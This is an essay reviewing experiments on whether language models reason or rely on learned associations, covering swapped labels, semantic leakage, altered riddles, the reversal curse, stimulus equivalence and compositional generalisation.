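Random labels give a model no alternative rule to learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore swapped the labels consistently, so that every good review was labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". With 16 examples of each label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across several tasks. The researchers scored answers against the true labels, so the model usually followed the swap. Smaller models mostly did not fall below chance. Large models also performed well when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels.

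Fine-tuning Google's PaLM models on instructions made them better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, but worse at following swapped labels, as if it had strengthened the usual meanings of the words.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, told models to swap the labels and gave no examples. Large models did this well on some tasks, such as judging whether a review was favourable. But across nine datasets, even GPT-4 did little better than guessing when it had to swap the original label names.

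Small models still had difficulty following swapped labels in 2025. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. After eight examples with swapped labels, Llama-3.1-8B followed the swap on about 52% of film reviews, close to chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples in a prompt cannot override what labels mean, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate has to be zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both.

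On reviews, one example with a swapped label lowered accuracy by five to ten percentage points, and eight lowered it by more than forty. This looks more like partial learning than a failure to learn. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, could learn swapped labels in tasks that depended on information in the prompt. Whether a model follows swapped labels therefore depends on the task as well as the model's size. These results are for small models and don't show how the much larger models of 2026 would respond.

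### One sentence of instruction

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tried to change a model's response with a single sentence. They told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, then measured how it would complete a sentence. In their example, "The cat chased the tiny gray" would naturally end with "mouse". After an instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse", "letter" was the more probable ending. Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the average probability of the substitute rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the usual word fell from 18% to 2%.

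The presence of "letter" in the prompt does not alone explain the change. An instruction to interpret "mouse" as "letter" contained the same two words but did not produce the switch in the sentence about the cat. So a one-sentence instruction can change the response to a cue at once, and the effect depends on which word the instruction redefines.

When the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the test, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The instruction was about how to read "letter", so a careful person might have gone on writing "mouse" for the animal. The model's earlier switch away from "mouse" therefore shows that the instruction had an immediate effect, but not that the model interpreted it correctly.

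A word can also work against the instruction that contains it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen2.5-7B had to answer questions without using a certain word, such as naming the capital of France without writing "Paris". The instruction made the forbidden word more probable in 27% of the model's failures and 13% of its successes.

The immediate switch from "mouse" to "letter" is hard to explain if all associations are in the weights and develop gradually. The weights did not change while the model read the instruction, so any stored link between the cat sentence and "mouse" was as strong as before. A theorist could count the instruction as part of the stimulus, but training must still have produced something that works for pairs of words in general. It cannot have built a separate link for each possible redefinition, because 50,000 words form about 2.5 billion ordered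 pairs.

The switch is easier to explain if associations can also form within the context. A model can hold new pairings in its activations, as when it recalls a telephone number from the prompt. With a learning rate of 1, DeltaNet's error-correcting rule stores a pairing completely after one exposure. An instruction that pairs "letter" with "mouse" could therefore create a temporary link that overrides the usual response.

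To explain the switch, such a link would have to run from the second word in the instruction back to the first, because "letter" replaced "mouse" after the instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse". A link from the first word to the second would have produced this switch after the opposite instruction. The experiment cannot rule out a backward link, because all five wordings that Goworek and Dubossarsky tried put the redefined word first. Researchers could put it second, with an instruction such as "Think of a mouse whenever you read the word 'letter'". If "letter" still replaced "mouse" in the sentence about the cat, word order could not determine the direction of the link.

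## Errors that follow familiar cues

A one-sentence instruction can override a model's usual response to a cue, but models sometimes give the usual response even when the text requires a different one. These errors are the best behavioural evidence for the associative account.

Correct answers to familiar questions do not help distinguish reasoning from learned association, because both would produce them. If someone changes a well-known riddle so that the old solution is wrong, a reasoner should usually notice, while an associative system should usually repeat the old solution. If the reasoner would repeat it 5% of the time and the associative system 95% of the time, each repetition favours the associative account by 19 to 1. Other wrong answers do little to separate the accounts, so the kind of error matters more than the number of errors.

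### Irrelevant details

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) describe what they call semantic leakage. They gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it answered "school bus driver". When told that a man likes koalas, it gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves.

They wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each with a control prompt that usually left out only the irrelevant detail, and tried them on 13 GPT and Llama models. A program then judged which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the detail. Without leakage, the answer to the full prompt should be closer half the time. On one measure of similarity, it was closer 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. A rate of 75% would result if half the answers leaked and the rest fell either way by chance, so it does not mean that three quarters of them leaked.

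Some of the leaks came from idioms. Given a prompt in which a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day. The idiom means she lost her nerve, so the word "feet" seems to have influenced the output in a way that the meaning of the sentence cannot explain.

A detail about one person can influence a language model's answer about another. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested nine models on prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The detail about the first person influenced answers about the second in all nine models, and in four the influence was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person. This makes the effect harder to explain as a reasonable guess about one person from the only fact available. In a second experiment, an unnamed person walked past something stereotypically female,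 such as a cosmetics store. This raised the share of answers that the person was female from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across male and female stereotypes, such incidental mentions had 73% of the effect of direct involvement, such as shopping at the store.

Most of the effect therefore came from the mere presence of the words, as the associative account predicts. Part of it may still reflect a sensible prediction about the text, since neighbouring sentences are usually related, even if it is a poor inference about Michael.

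Eight of the nine models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Greater size alone may not reduce leakage. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites an analysis by Smilga in which larger models leaked more, and Gonen and colleagues found more leakage in Llama models after fine-tuning on instructions.

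*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports that prompts can reduce a related effect, in which an irrelevant sentence changes the emotional tone of the answer. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), however, models told not to mention a concept mostly avoided naming it, but the association still affected the rest of what they wrote, which stayed closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that didn't include it.

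### Probable answers

Reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether or not the result is a likely sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still do better when the result was likely, because their training consists mainly of predicting likely text. GPT-4 reversed the list correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

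They found the same with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the decoded text was probable and 13% when it was improbable. It also did better on familiar versions of the task. Internet users often hide puzzle solutions with a shift of 13, which is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the same message used a shift of 12.

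Correct reasoning from uncertain evidence can also favour probable answers, so a preference for them is not always a sign of association. Suppose a decoder's uncertain reading of the letters favours "STAZ" over "STAY" by 20 to 1, but "STAY" is 1,000 times as common. Someone who weighed both facts correctly would choose "STAY" at odds of 50 to 1, much as readers correct a misprint. The results do show that GPT-4 was not carrying out the procedure exactly. If it had been, the letters alone would have determined its answer.

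### Sentence patterns

The cue can also be the grammar of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, along the lines of one thing having "a fundamental association with" another. They then changed the words or borrowed the pattern of a different kind of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, gave the expected answer this often:

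| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same grammatical type | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

When the sentence kept its usual pattern, replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference, a clear sign that the model was not using the sentence's meaning. The drop when the pattern changed is harder to interpret, because the wording was so vague that the pattern was the main clue to which fact to supply, and a good reasoner would have used it too. The score for random words also shows that grammar alone was not enough.

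Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not trained. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets in prompts reworded with synonyms, it was 69% accurate for familiar patterns and 36% for others. However, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. Prompts that a model gets wrong will often stay wrong after small rewording, so some drop was likely whatever the cause. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they do not know whether the model was trained on the relevant examples.

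### Riddles and car washes in 2026

Models from 2026 still gave familiar answers in place of correct ones. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer needs no trick.

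Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Of their errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% involved searching for a trick. People scored higher on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%).

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle to see whether it could recite the rest. Models did better on original riddles they had memorised than on those they had not, but worse on the altered versions of the memorised riddles. If the memorised riddles had simply been easier, models should have done better on both versions. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and scored 91% overall.

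In another example, which spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models answered that they should walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes this to salience bias, in which the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. They asked the same about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. The preference was the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". For both destinations it fell with distance along a curve of much the same shape, and the car wash lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount:

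preference at the car wash ≈ preference at the coffee shop + constant shift

Suppose a model's preference for walking to a coffee shop 100 metres away is 8, and changing the destination to a car wash subtracts 4. The total is 4, so the model still recommends walking. If the destination is several kilometres away and the preference for walking to a coffee shop is −1, the total is −5 and the model recommends driving. A model that took into account that the car must be at the car wash would recommend driving at every distance. These models instead added the effects of two cues, distance and destination, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The one model that answered the car wash question correctly had a preference curve of the same shape, but its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away.

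The models in this experiment had to answer immediately. Li and colleagues also gave ten models 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reversed the sensible choice. Each model's score was how often it chose the more demanding option when that was necessary, minus how often it did so when that was unnecessary. A model that ignored the edit would score 0, and a perfect model would score 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, about the same as the human raters' 0.867, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.610. Questions like the car wash one remained difficult. When a car needed new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

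### Reasoning step by step

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, correctly forming acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time. The difference returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. o1 was also still more accurate when the answer was more probable, with accuracy on shift ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

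A model reasoning at length can also solve a familiar problem instead of the altered version in the prompt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits by making the rabbits permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and solved the original puzzle. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 42%, compared with 46% for the model it was built from. The margins of error overlap, so this does not show that reasoning lowered accuracy, but there was no sign that it helped.

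In 2026, adding "Think step by step" to the paired everyday questions raised or lowered four models' scores by little more than 0.01. The test with altered riddles did not use extended reasoning, so it doesn't show how much that would help.

A language model's final answer can depend on how familiar a word is, and not only on the steps the model has written out. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), GPT-4 decoded words written in a shift cipher, working letter by letter before giving the whole word. For 34 of 100 common words shifted by four places, it made a mistake in the letters but still gave the right word. This happened for only one of 100 improbable strings.

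### People and performance

People show similar effects, such as recognising "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", which psychologists call semantic priming. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 42 open models on everyday reasoning questions. The more strongly the models favoured the right answer to a question, the more often people got it right, even after allowing for how common the word sequences were. People can also follow a proof, so a system that shows priming may do more than associate. A thorough associationist such as Thorndike would reply that human reasoning is associative too, in which case comparing models with people cannot settle whether association explains the models' behaviour.

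An error may also come from the conditions of a test. Millière and Buckner apply cognitive science's distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. GPT-4 averaged 32% on shift ciphers when it worked letter by letter, but was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers. It could therefore carry out the shift, and something about the letters caused the errors.

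*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short structured prompt. When a longer prompt contained the same instructions, the model was right at most 30% of the time.

Supporters of this defence could use it to excuse any failure, so they should name the interfering condition and show that removing it removes the error without revealing the answer. The number version of the cipher meets this standard. It is less clear whether the car wash prompt does, because an associationist can say that the short prompt supplied a better cue.

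### Wholly associative or mixed

Shift ciphers can help distinguish a wholly associative system from a mixed one, because the most familiar shift, 13, is also one of the hardest. A shift of 25 is easy for anyone who notices that moving each letter forward by one decodes it, so a shift of 13 needs the most steps.

A system that applied the rule exactly would always be right, but if it occasionally slipped, it would do worse as the number of steps grew. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, it would correctly decode a seven-letter word 93% of the time for a shift of one and 43% for a shift of twelve. A system that had only memorised examples should do best with a shift of 13, and one that favoured probable text should do better on common words.

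GPT-4 showed the last three patterns together. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew, rose again as the shift approached 25, and jumped at a shift of 13. It was also higher for common words. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. Prabhakar and colleagues confirmed that the number of steps still mattered for GPT-4 after accounting for how common each shift is online.

An associationist could suggest that the model had stored a link for each of the 650 combinations of letter and shift. Its accuracy should then have depended on how often it had met each combination, with no separate effect of the number of steps. A more plausible associationist account is that the model recites the alphabet from one letter to the next, and each link could fail. But these links do not determine where to stop. The model also has to keep track of the size of the shift and apply it to each new letter,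 which is closer to following a rule.

A wholly associative system should respond to an unfamiliar version of a task with the nearest familiar answer, however easy the task is. A mixed system should rely on familiarity most when its other processing is unreliable. The results for o1 fit the mixed pattern, since it did worse on shifts of 12 than on shifts of 13 only when the answer was improbable. The car wash results look more associative, because the answer was still based on the distance even though it takes very little reasoning to notice that the car has to be there.

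## Untrained relations and new combinations

Another way to test the associative account is to teach a learner some relations and see which others it can produce without being trained on them. A learner that only stores associations should know little beyond the pairs it was trained on. People go well beyond this, and language models do too in some conditions but fail completely in others.

### Stimulus equivalence

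In 1971 the American psychologist Murray Sidman worked with a teenager with an intellectual disability who was learning to read. Once the boy could match 20 spoken words both to pictures and to their written forms, he could also match the written words to the pictures and vice versa, though nobody had taught him to do either. As *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* points out, 40 trained relations had produced 40 untrained ones.

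*Naming, Stimulus Equivalence and Relational Frame Theory* (Regaço, Harte and colleagues, 2025) explains a definition that Sidman later borrowed from mathematics. Suppose an experimenter rewards someone for choosing B when shown A, and C when shown B. The three items form an equivalence class if, without being rewarded for these choices, the person then matches each item to itself (reflexivity), chooses A when shown B (symmetry) and chooses C when shown A (transitivity). In a class of six items, five trained relations can produce 25 others between different items.

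This surprised psychologists in Skinner's tradition, who assumed that a cue controls a response only if someone has rewarded that response to that cue. No one had rewarded the boy for choosing the picture of a cat when he saw the word "cat", and he could not have generalised from a similar cue, because the written word looks nothing like a cat.

A theory that allows links between ideas can explain part of the result. If A calls up B and B calls up C, then A can call up C through the chain. It is harder to explain why someone chooses A when shown B, because the trained link runs from A to B. Associations that run in both directions would explain this, but then animals should reverse trained links too, and they rarely do. Sidman's team found no such reversal, called symmetry, in monkeys or baboons, and later researchers have found it in pigeons only in special conditions.

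People, by contrast, reverse pairs even when it leads to mistakes. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025), participants learned by trial and error which coloured pattern went with which object, and which object went with which pattern. In one group, the reverse of a correct pair was never correct. When that reverse was one of the two options, participants chose correctly 54% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 71% on other trials. Reversing a pair despite the feedback looks more like an automatic link than a reasoned inference, so symmetry alone does not prove reasoning.

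Relational frame theory, which the psychologist Steven Hayes and others developed, explains equivalence as a general response learned from many examples. A parent rewards a child for saying "ball" when shown a ball, and for pointing to the ball on hearing "ball". After practice with enough objects and names, a child who learns a new pair in one direction can also respond in the other. On this theory, reward has strengthened a pattern of responding that applies to any pair of items, whatever they look like.

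Other cues determine which untrained relation a person derives. Someone who learns that A is bigger than B should conclude that B is smaller than A, not that B is bigger. In *Derived asymmetric and transitive relations using the go/no‐go procedure with compound stimuli*, Modenesi and Debert (2026) used red and blue backgrounds as cues, and all seven participants produced the untrained relations.

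Behaviour analysts still disagree about what produces equivalence. Sidman held that the reward arrangement itself produces it, without earlier practice on other pairs. Supporters of naming theory think people connect the items by naming them. Regaço and colleagues report that more than 30 years of experiments have not settled the question.

Relational frame theory gives behaviourists a much stronger account than simple conditioning does, but it also makes a prediction that could prove false. If the theory is right, a learner who has practised enough other pairs in both directions should be able to reverse a new pair learned in only one.

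### Equivalence in small networks

Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, tested three kinds of small neural network, two of which used attention. They trained each network from scratch to match items from four classes of six. For comparison, they used a program that only remembered which pairs had earned a reward and which had not. They ran each of the four learners once in each of 18 training conditions. Only six of the 72 runs reached 90% on any test of equivalence, and three of those six came from the comparison program.

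All six successes came when the wrong options in training included every item from the other classes. This lets a learner pass by elimination. For example, while learning to choose C1 when shown B1, it also learns that A2 and A3 are wrong answers to B1. If a symmetry test then shows B1 and offers A1, A2 and A3, the learner can choose A1 without having reversed the trained relation.

In the best condition, one network scored between 95% and 99% on the three tests, compared with 86% to 95% for the program. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the networks may also have relied on association, though similar scores do not prove that the networks and the program worked in the same way. Relational frame theory would also predict that these networks fail, because their training gave them no practice in reversing relations. Language models are a better test because their training data contains many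 reversible statements.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The largest model then answered new questions this often:

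| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

If the name had come before the description in training, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the description.

This follows from how next-token training works. Training on a sentence that begins "Daphne Barrington is the director of" makes the film's title more probable after those words. Training also corrects the model's prediction of the name, but the name comes before the title in the sentence, so no correction makes the name more probable after the title.

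Berglund and colleagues found a similar imbalance with facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. The cause is less certain here because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training text.

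Some statements should not be reversed, since "a wren is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a wren. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a valid reversal as one that uses the inverse relation, so "is the mother of" becomes "is the child of". The invented facts can be validly reversed because each description was meant to fit only one person.

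The result is strong evidence that training can store a fact as a one-way link. If training associated ideas with each other, word order could make the association stronger in one direction, but it should still work backwards to some extent. The stored facts behave more like Thorndike's connections between a situation and a response. For example, a cat that has learned to claw a loop in a certain box need not think of the box when it claws something.

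The result is also a problem for relational frame theory. Berglund and colleagues also trained the model on facts about other people in both orders, to show it that such facts are reversible, but this did not help. Pretraining on ordinary text had already given the model far more practice of the same kind.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order. To address this, they train the model on each text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This gives the model the missing order but does not teach it to infer one order from the other.

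### The same fact in the context

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, but very small models may fail to. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, a 2025 paper on models about the size of GPT-2, describes errors in which a model reads who a man's son is and then prefers the wrong name when asked for the son's father.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning with the same information. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts about the invented celebrities or put all the facts in its context. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when they were in context, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model favoured names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question.

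They also tested simple logical arguments with invented words. Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. It had some success after fine-tuning, but did much better with the statements in context.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that association could explain the partial success. If all troffs are glons and all glons are yomps, linking "troff" to "glon" and "glon" to "yomp" gives the right answer, that all troffs are yomps. The same chain of links gives a wrong answer when "some" replaces "all". If some doctors are musicians and some musicians are children, it does not follow that some doctors are children.

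Fine-tuned models did reverse some relations when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a system of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, and replaced the familiar words with invented ones. A model trained on the equivalent of "birds include eagles" sometimes correctly classified eagles as a type of bird. It may have used other facts from training, such as "eagles have wings", so this could be an indirect association instead of a reversal.

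The most effective remedy was to have a model read the training facts in context, write down what followed from them, and then add these conclusions to the fine-tuning text. Sometimes this worked better than leaving the facts in context. The model could therefore draw the conclusions, but it did not do so when it learned the facts through ordinary fine-tuning.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found the reversal curse in a model trained from scratch on relations among 1,000 invented items. The model saw 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. After ordinary next-token training, it reversed almost none of those 200 correctly. This is much more practice with reversible pairs than any psychologist has given a participant, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that such practice alone is enough to teach reversal.

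Masked training, which hides part of a sentence and trains the model to fill it in, worked better. Some models could use the words on both sides of the gap. Others first read a copy with the gap, then learned to predict the complete sentence in the usual order. The table shows how often each kind of model reversed facts it had seen in one direction. The last column shows results when training never hid the item the reversed question asked for.

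| Facts | Reading both sides of the gap | Reading a copy with a gap first | Requested item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations among invented items | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons with nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models succeeded only if they had practised predicting the first item from the second, as a theory of one-way links predicts. Their internal activity for a fact also remained very different from their activity for its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored each direction as a separate entry. However, the researchers looked only for simple, linear connections between the two directions, so the models could have linked them in a more complicated way.

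These experiments used fairly small models, and a larger model that writes out its reasoning could avoid the problem. Asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. The fact would then be in the context, where the model can reverse it. The weights would still link the two names in only one direction, but the system as a whole would not be limited to that direction.

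### Inferring an unnamed city

Training can also give a model knowledge that no training example contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and Paris, which appeared only as a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

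The model had to combine information from separate examples to identify the city, because no single distance was enough. A place 340 kilometres from London could lie anywhere on a circle. Adding its distance from Berlin would usually narrow this to two points, and a third distance can settle which one is right.

Gradient descent can link the code number to Paris without an explicit geometric calculation. The pretrained model encodes roughly how far Paris is from many places. If training makes the internal pattern for the code number more like the pattern for Paris, predictions of all the distances improve together. The model can then use other information about Paris, such as the country it is in.

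The code number and "Paris" had never occurred together. An associationist can still describe the outcome as a link from the code number to Paris, but that link cannot simply record a pairing. The outcome is easier to reconcile with learning from prediction error, provided that training can change internal features. It weakens the claim that a model must learn each link between a context and a token separately.

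Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed mathematical function. The models could sometimes define the function and even calculate its inverse. This can be reconciled with the reversal curse, because a model that identifies a function as "add five" can use its existing knowledge of subtraction, but it has no such knowledge about an invented film director.

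This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures. Still, a model's weights can hold more than one-way links between the items in training sentences. How flexibly a model can use a new fact seems to depend partly on whether it can connect the fact to something it has already learned.

### Who wronged whom

To reverse a pair, a learner must get from one item to the other, but to understand a sentence it must also know what role each item plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on associationism compares "Audrey wronged Max" with "Max wronged Audrey". Both contain the same three parts but lead to opposite conclusions about who owes an apology. A mind that only links Audrey, wronging and Max cannot tell the two thoughts apart.

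One-way links solve the problem only for a single sentence. Suppose that Audrey wronged Max and Max wronged Bill. A learner that links each word to the next links "Audrey" and "Max" to "wronged", and "wronged" to "Max" and "Bill". Starting from "Audrey", it reaches "wronged", but its links don't determine whether "Max" or "Bill" comes next.

Next-token training can produce a link from the whole phrase "Audrey wronged" to "Max", which would avoid this confusion. But a model could use that link to answer only "Whom did Audrey wrong?" and not "Who wronged Max?", which is another case of the reversal curse.

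A similar problem arises with objects and their properties. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a network with separate units for red, green, apple and pear. If all four are active, their activity doesn't show which fruit is red and which is green. The network needs a way to bind each colour to the right fruit.

Binding can also distinguish the sentences about Audrey and Max. The learner would connect Audrey with the role of wrongdoer and Max with the role of victim, and do the reverse for the opposite sentence. These connections are a kind of link, but the roles are structure that a pure associationist does not allow.

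Roles would also explain what philosophers call systematicity. Anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued from this that a neural network either fails to explain systematic thought or explains it only by running a classical system, which manipulates symbols according to rules.

Success of this kind would refute the associative account of the trained model, but not of learning. A model might also bind items to roles well enough for most purposes without following exact rules, a possibility the dilemma makes easy to overlook.

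The internal activity of language models suggests that they do bind items. Millière and Buckner describe work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that models mark items that belong together with a shared pattern of activity. If a prompt says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, a model can add one marker to its patterns for Alice and Paris and another to those for Bob and Rome. It can then answer where Alice lives by finding the place that has the same marker as Alice.

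An associationist could fairly call this a temporary association formed in a single exposure, but a marker that works for any person and any place is very different from a stored link between "Alice" and "Paris". Feng and Steinhardt found the marker in specific binding tasks, so their result does not show that models always track who did what to whom.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Researchers test systematicity by keeping certain combinations out of the training text. Some tests put a known word in a familiar grammatical position where that word did not appear in training. According to Millière and Buckner, standard models get almost all of these right. Other tests use a new grammatical structure. For example, a model might see "the cup on the table" in training and then have to handle "the cup on the table in the room beside the kitchen". Yao and Koller (2022) found that standard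 models failed these tests almost completely.

Later work traced part of this failure to how the tests were written. In the training examples, certain structures always appeared in certain positions, and models learned to rely on position. When researchers removed these misleading regularities without changing the meanings, the models improved significantly. The original failure is therefore weaker evidence for the associationist view that models only fill gaps in familiar patterns.

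In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni changed the training instead. They trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages, each with its own words and rules, to work out a new language from a few examples. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, someone who understands "fep" should answer "wif fep" with three green circles.

Lake and Baroni's network matched human accuracy on new languages and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. This resembles the learning that relational frame theory describes, because practice on many examples taught the network a general way of responding to new ones. The reversal experiments gave a different result, but the model in those experiments had to reverse facts stored in its weights, whereas Lake and Baroni's network received the examples in its input.

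Critics, including Woydt and colleagues (2025), argue that the network was not truly systematic. It failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, and its answers could change with arbitrary choices, such as which word was given which meaning. It could not extend a rule to more repetitions than it had seen in training, whereas a person who has learned that "fep" means three times should have little trouble with a new word for five times.

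These failures show that the network had not learned fully general rules. But it had learned more than a list of pairs, because it could interpret new words from a few examples. A system that generalises within limits set by its training does not fit easily into either side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. People also make unsystematic mistakes, so those limits alone do not show that a network works differently from a person.

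### New results and recombination

Some of these abilities have improved a great deal since these experiments. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small interactive games whose rules they have to discover by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best models scored below 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. The model got that score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard one.

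A behaviourist could describe this as learning from consequences. Much like Thorndike's cats, the model does more of what works in response to the results of its actions. Its weights stay fixed during the game, so the learning must happen in the context. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model discovered rules or gradually settled on successful actions. We would also need to know how much experience it needed and how it responded when a rule changed.

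Mathematical discoveries are harder for the associative account to explain. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each with three parts joined by "or". With n variables, trying every possibility takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n, and many other results in computer science assumed it.

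In October 2026, AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's separate refutation, which included a computer-checked proof.

Behaviourists usually reply that new behaviour recombines elements the learner already has. This is true of the refutation, but also of every mathematical proof. A formal proof consists of steps that known rules allow, just as a novel consists of familiar letters. If any arrangement counts as recombination, almost any output is consistent with the reply, except one containing an element the model had never encountered and could not build from others.

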